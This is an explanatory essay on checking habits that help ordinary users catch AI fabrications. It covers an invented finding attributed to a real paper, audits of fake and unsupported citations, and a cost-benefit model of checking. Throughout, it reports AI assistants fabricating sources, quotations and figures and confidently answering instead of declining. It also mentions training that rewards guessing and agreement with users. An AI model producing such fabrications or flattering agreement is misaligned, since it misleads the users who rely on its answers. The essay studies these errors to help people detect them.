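# Which checking habits let ordinary users catch AI fabrications

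## What AI fabrications are and how a user can check for them

AI assistants are chatbots and AI search tools that answer questions in prose, with or without searching the web. Their answers sometimes contain fabrications, which are plausible but false or unsupported output, including invented sources and findings. Researchers usually call these "hallucinations" and define them in slightly different ways. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts inaccurate output that looks plausible. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, count plausible output that is unfaithful to the relevant source, policy, evidence or decision context. The second definition usefully also covers an answer that credits a paper with a finding it does not contain, even if someone else did find it.

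*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a made-up finding attributed to a real paper. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth, an academic who writes a newsletter about AI, asked the assistant Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper dated from 2019 and proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. In fact, *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018) studied poems about environmental change that members of two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, wrote in workshops. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such things happen, but the paper is public, so anyone can work out which checks would have exposed the error.

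### Why a language model produces them

A language model, the system underneath an AI assistant, writes by predicting which word is likely to come next, given the words so far and the patterns in its training text. That step doesn't check whether the sentence is true. The likely words are usually true for a fact that the training text repeats thousands of times, but they may not be for the contents of one little-known article. For example, a sentence that begins "the study found that poetry improves memory by" is likely to continue with a percentage, so the model will give one whether or not it is correct.

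Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that statistical pressure in training produces errors where a model cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. They also blame the way developers grade models. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero, so developers who tune for the score end up with models that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which can also encourage guessing.

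Researchers disagree about how far better training can reduce these errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of them across all possible inputs. The paper also cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The two results are compatible, because errors can become much rarer without disappearing. Users would still have to find out whether a particular answer is wrong.

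Web search helps because it gives the model actual documents to draw on, but the model still composes the answer by prediction, and the documents may be wrong, contradictory or unserious. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview found an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented it as fact.

All this explains why the look of an answer is such a poor guide. The same process writes the true sentences and the false ones, in the same tone, and Blanchard and colleagues note that correct and hallucinated responses can share fluency, confidence and rhetorical coherence. Detail is especially misleading. In a human-written report a figure such as 27% normally means that somebody measured something, or at least went to the trouble of lying about it. For a language model a precise number costs no more than a vague one. Illingworth remarks that the figure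 made the sentence "feel checked", and that with somebody else's paper the summary alone would have given no way of knowing. (Whether fabrications persuade people because of their fluency is a separate question, and one on which Shao still wanted to see evidence.)

### Four checks on one invented finding

The easiest check is an existence check, which catches invented references by looking up whether a cited work, case, person or product exists. A search for the title leads to a university catalogue entry for Illingworth and Jack, which gives the journal, *Climate Risk Management*, and a publication date of 31 January 2018. The reference is genuine, so the check exposes only the wrong year. A one-year error is easy to dismiss because the online and print dates of journal articles often differ, and a user who has just confirmed that the paper is real may well trust the 27% figure more than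 before.

A support check means opening the cited source to see whether it contains the claim. In this case the abstract is nearly enough. Illingworth and Jack used interpretive phenomenology, a method for exploring how people experience part of their lives, to study five poems, four from the Manchester group and one from the Bristol group. They state that the work does not attempt to demonstrate behavioural change in the participants. They did not test anyone's memory, and a study of this design could not have produced a percentage improvement. A reader with no training in the field could see the mismatch by skimming the article's first page. Illingworth estimates that checking a figure typically takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten with some reading around it.

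The support check can also catch a subtler error that Illingworth calls the overclaim, in which the source is real and on topic but the summary goes beyond it. For instance, the summary might turn a correlation into a cause or present a limitation as a key finding. Illingworth reports that made-up references have almost stopped appearing in his own use, and that the errors he meets now are overclaims. If other people's experience is similar, they will find more and more often that a cited source exists, but that will be less useful for judging whether the summary is accurate.

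In an independent search, the user looks for the claim itself and ignores any links the assistant gave. The results here could easily mislead because related research exists. For example, the Psychonomic Society's *Roses are red, violets are blue* is an article about experiments in which reading a rhyme reactivated earlier parts of a poem, and it calls rhymes important memory cues. A hurried user might take that as confirmation, but a more careful one would notice that the article concerns a different study by different people and that the 27% still has no source. Independent search works best on claims about the world, such as whether a medicine is safe with alcohol, because many sources address the same question. It is less suited to claims about what a particular document contains, which the user can check by reading the document.

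The last option is a second-AI check, which means putting the same question or claim to another AI system. Illingworth does not report trying one, so we can only guess at the result. A system that retrieved the article and worked from the text would probably describe a qualitative study of poems, and the user could see from the conflict that at least one answer was wrong. A system without the text might invent a different finding or go along with the first. A neutral question such as "What did this paper measure, and how?" is better than "Did this paper find that poetry boosts memory by 27%?", which supplies the false figure and invites a yes. Human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement. Even with a neutral question, agreement between two systems is weaker evidence than a look at the paper, since both may have learned from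 much the same text.

Illingworth's routine begins by asking the assistant for the title, author, year and link behind every number and factual statement, along with the exact sentence that supports it. This request is preparation for the support check, not a fifth check. The assistant can invent both the source and the quoted sentence, so the user still has to open the source and confirm that it supports the claim.

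### Lateral reading, SIFT and answers without an author

Most advice on checking online information predates AI assistants and concerns websites. Its central idea comes from *Lateral Reading*, for which Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched professional fact-checkers at work. Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources report about it or its claims. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on an unfamiliar organisation's page before looking the organisation up in a search engine. The opposite, vertical reading, means staying on the page and judging it by its own features. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the features that college students go by: a scientific-looking layout, an abstract, references, a logo and the domain name. Judging an AI answer by its confident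 tone, exact figures or citation links is also vertical reading.

Mike Caulfield, who taught web literacy at Washington State University Vancouver, packaged lateral reading for students as SIFT. Caulfield (2019), in *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, lists four steps:

- Stop, and ask whether you know the source and its reputation.
- Investigate the source, meaning its expertise and its agenda.
- Find better coverage of the claim elsewhere.
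- Trace claims, quotes and media to their original context.

The third step is close to an independent search. The fourth is a support check when a claim rests on a cited paper. One of Caulfield's 2019 examples is a claim about a new medical treatment, where the reader cannot be certain that the research paper "really said that".

AI answers disrupt the second step. A user can look up a newspaper or a lobby group and learn something about everything it publishes. Looking up an AI assistant reveals which company made it and perhaps how it scores on average, but that does little to show which sentences in an answer are true. The answer has no author whose record in poetry research the user could check and, as Shao observes, often no identifiable agenda. The answer also may not have come from the sources the assistant gives. Caulfield told the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed that for AI, provenance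 is "a little bit of a bolt on afterthought".

For some years, Caulfield told people who wanted a SIFT for AI that SIFT already did the job. In his 2026 draft, *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, he argues instead that people should start with the claim every time, and that investigating whoever delivered it is now mostly like asking a mail carrier about the contents of a flyer. The user first enters the claim into an AI system, then asks for the evidence, then asks for better sources, and finally clicks through to see whether the AI has represented them accurately. Caulfield sums up the last step as "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM" (large language model). A classroom exercise in his *SIFT for AI* shows what this step can reveal. Students followed a link about chocolate and memory to a news page and then to the journal article, whose highlights mentioned flavanols but not chocolate.

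Caulfield presents the revision as untested. Three of the four steps take place inside the kind of system whose output is in doubt, so a user who stops early may have collected several fabrications instead of one. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield answers that each step adds something by itself, and that people should go further when they plan to share a claim, when something is at stake or when the claim has stirred strong emotion. That seems reasonable for idle curiosity. But the essay's demonstration relies on an AI-supplied figure, about $60,000 in revenue from one busy Saturday at a bowling centre, which Caulfield calls striking and leaves untraced. He acknowledges this and says anyone past the curiosity stage should trace it. Still, like the 27%, it is the sort of detail that people remember and repeat.

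### Doubting, checking and acting on an answer

Catching fabrications depends on more than knowing these methods. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often treat as one. Skepticism is recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking. Verification is checking it against one or more other sources, and its two levels are attempting the check and detecting the error. Reliance is whether the response affects what the person decides.

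Any of these can occur without the others. Someone preparing a talk on poetry might doubt the 27% but put it on a slide anyway for lack of time, which is skepticism and reliance without verification. Another speaker might drop the figure on a hunch. That is the right decision here, but doing it routinely would throw out true findings along with false ones. A third might look the paper up, see that it exists and use the figure confidently. This speaker's attempt to check counts as verification, even though it missed the error.

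Of the 18 studies in the table in Blanchard and colleagues' review, nearly all measure reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. When a warning label changes people's final answers, they may have become warier of everything without checking anything. The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which discrediting AI as a source made participants more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

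Blanchard and colleagues trace skepticism to two origins. Readers may notice a problem in the response, such as an implausible statement or a contradiction, or they may know that a certain type of content, such as numbers, citations or medical guidance, tends to be error-prone or high-stakes. Most readers of Illingworth's summary would have noticed little wrong, unless they wondered why a paper on talking to underserved audiences about environmental change would report a memory score. But knowing that numbers are error-prone would have given them reason enough to open the paper, because the claim contained one.

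### What makes a check a habit

Illingworth caught the error because he recognised his own work, which nobody can make a habit of. A checking habit needs a definite action and a trigger that a person can notice without already suspecting a mistake. The students whom Brodsky and colleagues studied learned to fact-check any content that provoked a strong emotion. That rule suits social media better than AI answers, since most fabrications are as bland as the text around them. Illingworth now follows a rule with a better trigger for AI answers: he gets and opens the original source for any number, and for any statement he intends to repeat. A person who follows this rule will check many answers that they would have skipped if they had waited to feel suspicious.

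Students who read laterally when a test requires it may not do so unprompted at home. Caulfield's project page, *SIFT*, lists this as a limit of the research, along with uncertainty about how long the gains last. Illingworth suggests putting the request for sources into an assistant's custom instructions, so that every answer comes with links and supporting quotations. Users then don't have to remember to ask for sources, but they still have to open them.

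## What audits find wrong in AI answers

The invented 27% was one error in one summary. Researchers audit AI assistants to find out how common such errors are. They put a set of questions to one or more systems and compare the answers with the cited pages, library databases or expert judgment. Reported error rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%. Some of that variation comes from real differences between systems, but much of it comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted as an error. Citing a paper that doesn't exist and accurately summarizing a bad website are different failures, and users need different checks to catch them.

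### Sources that do not exist

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each model was asked for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. A program searched for each title in academic databases and then on the open web, and rejected the reference if it found no title that was about 90% similar. It rejected 50.3% of the 331,809 references it could read. The rejection rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, and was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the rejected references by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

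These results don't show that half the references in everyday AI answers are fake, and Xu, Qiu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of real-world prevalence. Their prompt demanded a fixed number of references, which pushes a model to invent some once it runs out of papers it can reproduce. The test also checked only titles, so a real paper counted as valid even if it was irrelevant to the topic. The pattern of errors is probably more useful to a reader than the average. The program rejected 27.6% of references dated 2000 and 98.8% of those dated 2025, and the titles that recurred most across repeated runs were famous papers. Readers therefore have the most reason to check that a reference exists when it is to a recent, little-known work.

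Web search does not rule out invented sources. Turning it on made no consistent difference in the GhostCite test, and an earlier comparison of search tools also found made-up links. In that comparison, published in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. Across 1,600 queries, they gave fabricated links, links to copies on other sites, and wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The researchers had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original within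 the first three results, so a user could have caught these errors by pasting the excerpt into a search box.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Assistants that search the web can also link a sentence to a real page that does not support it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, looked for this in the summaries Google places above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they entered 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each claim with the text of every page the Overview cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and ended up agreeing with 98.

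The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One Overview, for instance, named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but none of its sources did. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims, such as a statement that Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. For the other 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

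People read whole answers, though, so a rate per claim understates how often they encounter unsupported claims. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and only 41.9% of Overviews had support for every one. That figure would be nearer 22% if the unsupported claims fell at random, so they seem to cluster in certain answers. Part of the clustering comes from weather searches and from those uncollected pages. Even so, a user who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

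Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found much worse results for the same Google product. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 health questions and received Overviews for 96.4% of them. A classifier called HallOumi compared each cited statement with its cited pages. After correcting for the classifier's strictness, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements (confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

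Health was the best category for Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, with 94.8% of claims supported (though from only 74 Overviews), so the subject does not explain the gap. But most of the trending searches had four words or fewer, while Agnoli and colleagues used questions that averaged 44 words, taken from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations for testing AI models. The two teams also counted support differently. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted it from any page the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues required it from the pages attached to the particular statement. A user who clicks the link beside a sentence is applying the stricter test, so the 56.7% is probably the better guide to what they will find for long health questions.

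Broadcasters' latest large audit of AI news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a significant sourcing issue in 31% and a significant accuracy issue in 20%. Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, and the other three had them in 15% to 24%. Sourcing issues included missing and unverifiable sources as well as unsupported claims. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do.

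Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the Unite union and the city council, but the quoted words appear nowhere in the BBC articles it cited. Users can check a quotation quickly by searching the cited page for the exact words.

### Unreliable sources, faithfully reported

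An audit that compares answers with their cited pages counts an answer as correct if it accurately repeats a bad page. Google's April Fool's story about bees powering computers would pass, and so would much satire. In the EBU audit, Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with jokes from a Radio France comedy segment, though it also garbled a quotation and linked to the wrong video. These comparisons therefore can't show how often this kind of error occurs, and the evidence comes from studies of which sources the assistants use.

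Evidence on the credibility of the sources Google's Overviews cite is mixed. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored websites with an index built from expert and crowd ratings. They found that the sites Overviews cited were more credible than those on the full first page of results but slightly less credible than the top three. For health, Agnoli and colleagues found that Overviews relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD, and less on government and academic sites, than the top five results did. In the trending searches, a source's credibility was also largely independent of whether it supported the claim, so a citation to a respected source is weak evidence that a sentence is accurate.

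NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a harder test, which used deliberate falsehoods. In this experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states and did better than search engines. AI summaries in search results did worse than the chatbots but also pushed back most of the time. A month later, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had found AI serving content from those outlets. Both findings can be true, because an assistant may reject a well-known falsehood and still draw on the outlets that publish such falsehoods.

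Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and claims about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. The test shows that such failures still happened in August 2026, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. The errors after publication matter most for checking, because by then an independent search could have found a correction.

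AI answers may leave out good sources for reasons unrelated to their quality. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on current news, found that 28.5% of Grok 4's answers linked to the BBC, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5's and none of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The researchers attribute this largely to the BBC's restrictions on automated copying and to which companies respect them.

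### Outdated answers and missed conditions

In the EBU tests in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Pope Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The article was real and supported the claim, so a user would have needed to notice its date to catch the error.

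How often such errors occur depends heavily on the question. The journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. This suggests that users can decide whether to check an answer before they read it, by asking whether the facts could have changed recently.

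An answer can also be correct but address a different question from the one the user asked. The Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts *were* stuck in space. Gemini replied that none were currently stranded and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction. But after their spacecraft malfunctioned, two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days.

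In medicine, the qualification an answer omits may be the part that matters. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, 32.3% for awareness of context and 21.6% for completeness, and omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. The criteria were better suited to somewhat longer answers, which probably lowered the scores. But in 2,065 cases the physicians had also listed specific wrong or potentially harmful statements to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews in those cases contained at least one.

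### What the rates leave out

An unsupported claim may still be true. The start-up Oumi tested Google's Overviews for the *New York Times* with 4,326 searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that in the later of two rounds, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the *correct* answers. (Google said the study had "serious holes".) Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an Overview and how accurate it was, and Overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest. Some apparent errors come from the audit itself. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found support for only 48% of claims in their climate category, mainly because the Overviews gave live weather figures and the cited pages had changed by the time the audit program read them. When a cited page doesn't support a claim,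 the user needs another source to judge whether the claim is true.

Auditors often choose questions they expect chatbots to get wrong. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard draws its prompts from a catalogue of known false claims and words some of them to lead the chatbot toward the false claim. Full Fact also asked about fakes. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses, but chatbots are much less likely to get an everyday question wrong, such as how long to boil an egg. Results also vary with who judges the answers. On the same 100 health statements, human coders found support for 67% and HallOumi for 54%. The journalists in the EBU audit worked for broadcasters that are pressing regulators to act on this issue, according to the EBU's press release (2025).

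### How the newest assistants differ

The rates also go out of date quickly, as newer models have replaced most of those in the 2025 audits. The BBC ran its test twice, in December 2024 and in May and June 2025, and the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The number of answers without a direct link fell from 25 to one. The comparison is rough, because the first round used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones. The accuracy of Google's Overviews on a standard set of factual questions also rose, from 85% to 91%, between Oumi's two rounds, as Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* dates those rounds to October and February.

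The newer Overviews were more often correct, but users who clicked the links were less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, The Decoder reports. Combined with the rise in accuracy, these figures imply that answers both correct and fully supported by their links fell from about 54% of all answers to 40%.

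The newer assistants also rarely decline to answer. The EBU report cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Users have therefore largely lost one sign that a question is difficult. The assistants of 2026 give fewer wrong answers and more links than those of 2024 and early 2025, but their remaining errors are harder to spot from the answer alone. Most of the 2026 measurements concern Google's free Overviews, however, and may not hold for the strongest paid assistants.

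### Which check exposes which error

| Error | Example | Checks able to expose it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reference whose title is in no database | Existence check; support check, since there is nothing to open | Independent search, if the claim happens to be true; second-AI check that judges only whether the reference looks plausible |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Made-up quotations credited to BBC articles | Support check | Existence check; independent search, if other pages make the same or a similar claim |
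| Faithful report of an unreliable source | An April Fool's story presented as fact | Lateral reading about the source; independent search | Existence check; support check; second-AI check that draws on the same page |
| Outdated answer | A 2006 vaccine trial described as under way | Independent search for recent reports; support check that includes the page's date | Existence check; support check that ignores the date; second-AI check without web search |
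| Missed condition in the question | An answer about astronauts stranded now, when the question was about the past | Rereading the question beside the answer, then an independent search that includes the condition | Existence check; support check; second-AI check that leaves the condition out |

Opening a source to check that it supports a claim also confirms that the source exists, so a separate existence check is unnecessary. A support check doesn't detect bad or outdated sources, but an independent search often can.

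Xu, Qiu and colleagues also tested a form of second-AI check. They gave their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid, with web search switched on. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but looking up the title directly is a simple alternative.

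Missed conditions are hard to catch with any of these methods, because every sentence in the answer may be true and every link reliable. A user with kidney disease who asks about a painkiller can confirm the standard dose on a reliable website and still have the wrong dose. To catch the error, the user would need to include kidney disease in the search.

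## When a check is worth its effort in theory

Every check takes time, and usually it only confirms what the assistant wrote. Nobody can open a source for every sentence they read, so users need some way to decide which claims deserve the effort. A standard approach is to compare what a check would save on average with what it would cost. The check is worth making when

p × d × L > C + (1 − p) × f × R

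On the left, p is the chance that the claim is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, and L is the loss the user avoids by finding it. On the right, C is the time and effort the check takes. The last term covers rejecting a true claim, where 1 − p is the chance that the claim is true, f is the chance that the check leads the user to reject it, and R is the resulting loss. This can easily happen when an answer is correct but its link does not support it.

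*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar sum to model workers who can hand tasks to an AI system. There, the gain from finding an error also depends on whether the worker can then do the task correctly, and how much effort that takes. L also depends on this, because learning that a dose is wrong helps less if the user can't find the right one.

### A restaurant and a drug dose

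Suppose someone asks an assistant for a restaurant's opening hours and for the dose of a common painkiller. All the inputs in this table are assumptions, with losses converted into minutes so they can be compared.

| | Opening hours | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the answer is wrong (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance the check finds the error (d) | 90% | 90% |
| Loss avoided (L) | 20 minutes (a wasted trip) | 2,000 minutes (about two days of illness) |
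| Cost of the check (C) | 1 minute (the restaurant's website) | 3 minutes (the package leaflet) |
| Chance of rejecting a true answer (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Cost of rejecting a true answer (R) | 10 minutes (a worse meal elsewhere) | 15 minutes (a call to a pharmacist) |
| Expected saving | 0.9 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Expected cost | about 1.2 minutes | about 3.3 minutes |

The restaurant check is not quite worth making, but it would be if a wasted trip took an hour or if the chance of error, p, were above about 7%. The dose check would be worth making even if only one answer in 500 were wrong. The stakes are a more practical guide than p, because users can only guess at p but usually have a fair idea of how bad a mistake would be.

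Near the break-even point, small changes can decide whether a check is worthwhile. The restaurant check would be worth doing if it took 30 seconds instead of a minute. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, tiny differences in people's ability to verify can switch them between doing a task themselves, delegating it with checks and delegating it without any.

The model also separates the worker's losses from the employer's. A worker may sensibly skip a check that the employer would want, because the employer bears most of the damage from an error. Similarly, a person who forwards a false health claim to relatives loses little, so L needs to include what the relatives might lose.

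### Several claims in one answer

Small error rates add up over a long answer. If ten claims each have an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one error. Checking all ten with a method that finds 90% of errors would cut the chance of a remaining error to about 5%, but would take ten times the effort of one check.

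Errors are rarely independent, though. In Google's AI Overviews, unsupported claims clustered in certain answers. For the same average number of errors, clustering means fewer answers contain any, but those that do contain more of them.

The 40% matters to someone who pastes the whole answer into a report, but most people act on only one or two of the claims. For a reader who wants the drug's dose and ignores its history, the relevant chance is still 5%, and one check is enough.

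### Suspicion and discernment

In practice, people often decide what to check by whether a claim seems wrong. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how good they are at this. It starts from the hit rate, the share of false claims that a person flags, and the false alarm rate, the share of true claims that the person wrongly flags. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard formulas:

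d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells false claims from true ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before flagging a claim. A negative c means the person flags readily.

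Someone who flags 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If a worrying news story about AI leads them to flag 90% of false claims and 35% of true ones, their d′ barely changes, to 1.67, but their c falls to −0.45. They catch more errors because they have become more suspicious of all claims, not because they are better at telling false claims from true ones.

Public campaigns against misinformation can also make people more sceptical of accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found that common measures had this effect in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

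When most claims are true, extra suspicion mostly adds false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false. At the original hit and false alarm rates, the person flags 40 false claims and 190 true ones, so about 17% of the flagged claims are false. After the news story, they flag 45 false claims and about 333 true ones, and the share falls to about 12%.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what the person does next. Someone who rejects every flagged claim throws away 190 true claims to avoid 40 false ones. Someone who checks them, at Illingworth's estimate of two minutes each, spends under 12 minutes for every error found, assuming the check always works. Checking all 1,000 claims would take 40 minutes per error, though it would also catch the ten false claims that seemed fine. Suspicion is therefore useful for choosing what to check if it is better than chance. A hit rate of 80% is probably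 too high for fabrications that look just like the true sentences around them.

Software that flags citations has the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that verify references, concludes that the tools are worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common or a person reviews the flags.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, note that people generally need little evidence to accept a statement, because most of what they encounter is true. They add that training people to tell true from false will do little for those who fall for misinformation because they accept nearly everything.

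Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, applied signal detection to chatbot answers. They gave 196 students a quiz of 30 hard questions, and those with a simulated chatbot received wrong answers to nine. One wrong answer credited Hearst Castle to a fictitious immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni instead of its architect, Julia Morgan. Students whose chatbot used polite phrases were slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones, and more reluctant to accept answers in general. The 30% error rate and the immediate feedback after each question make the results a poor guide to everyday use, but the method could show whether a checking lesson helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them doubt all answers more.

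### Experiments on the cost of checking

People may not weigh effort against benefit in this way. Earlier experiments found that showing people an AI system's explanation did not stop them from accepting its wrong answers, and some researchers blamed built-in mental biases. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that people choose how much effort to put in. They argued that checking the explanations in the earlier studies took about as much work as doing the task itself.

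They tested this in five studies with 731 paid online participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

When people saw only the AI's suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Adding a highlighted path made no clear difference on either, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. It did reduce overreliance on the hardest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided.

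Vasconcelos and colleagues then varied how hard the explanation was to check. When the AI gave its path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong answers than when it highlighted the path, and about as many as when it gave no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.

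A group of 114 people also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their payment to get the explanation. They gave up more for it on harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions.

These results support two parts of the calculation, the effort a check takes and the loss it avoids. They don't show how people respond to the chance of error, because the AI's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. The researchers also didn't find the effect they expected from how much a person enjoys difficult thinking.

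The bigger problem with applying the mazes to AI answers is that a maze contains the evidence needed to check it. Anyone can see a line going through a wall, but nothing in the sentence about poetry and a 27% memory gain showed whether it was true. A longer explanation from the assistant would have added text to read but no evidence. Blanchard and colleagues' review also distinguishes sources, which make an answer easier to verify, from explanations, which may only make it feel complete. The nearest equivalent to the highlighted path is probably a link that opens the source at the exact sentence.

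Users' own reports also fit the cost-benefit account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), participants cited the consequences of a wrong answer and their own knowledge of the subject as reasons for checking or not checking. Some said they check only when an answer looks strange, a habit that would let most fabrications through.

### Why people miss rare errors

The sum uses a fixed chance that a check finds an error. Research on visual search suggests that this chance falls when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target among other objects. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the same effect with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards.

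*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they would report one (a higher criterion). This effect was very large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker. Rarity had no clear effect on how well people could tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity).

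The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, so people learned how rare the targets were. Without feedback, the effect shrinks, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, as people start to count borderline cases as targets. AI users get feedback on only some answers. They find out whether the restaurant is open when they drive there, but they may never hear that the 27% they quoted was invented. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect for claims like the 27%.

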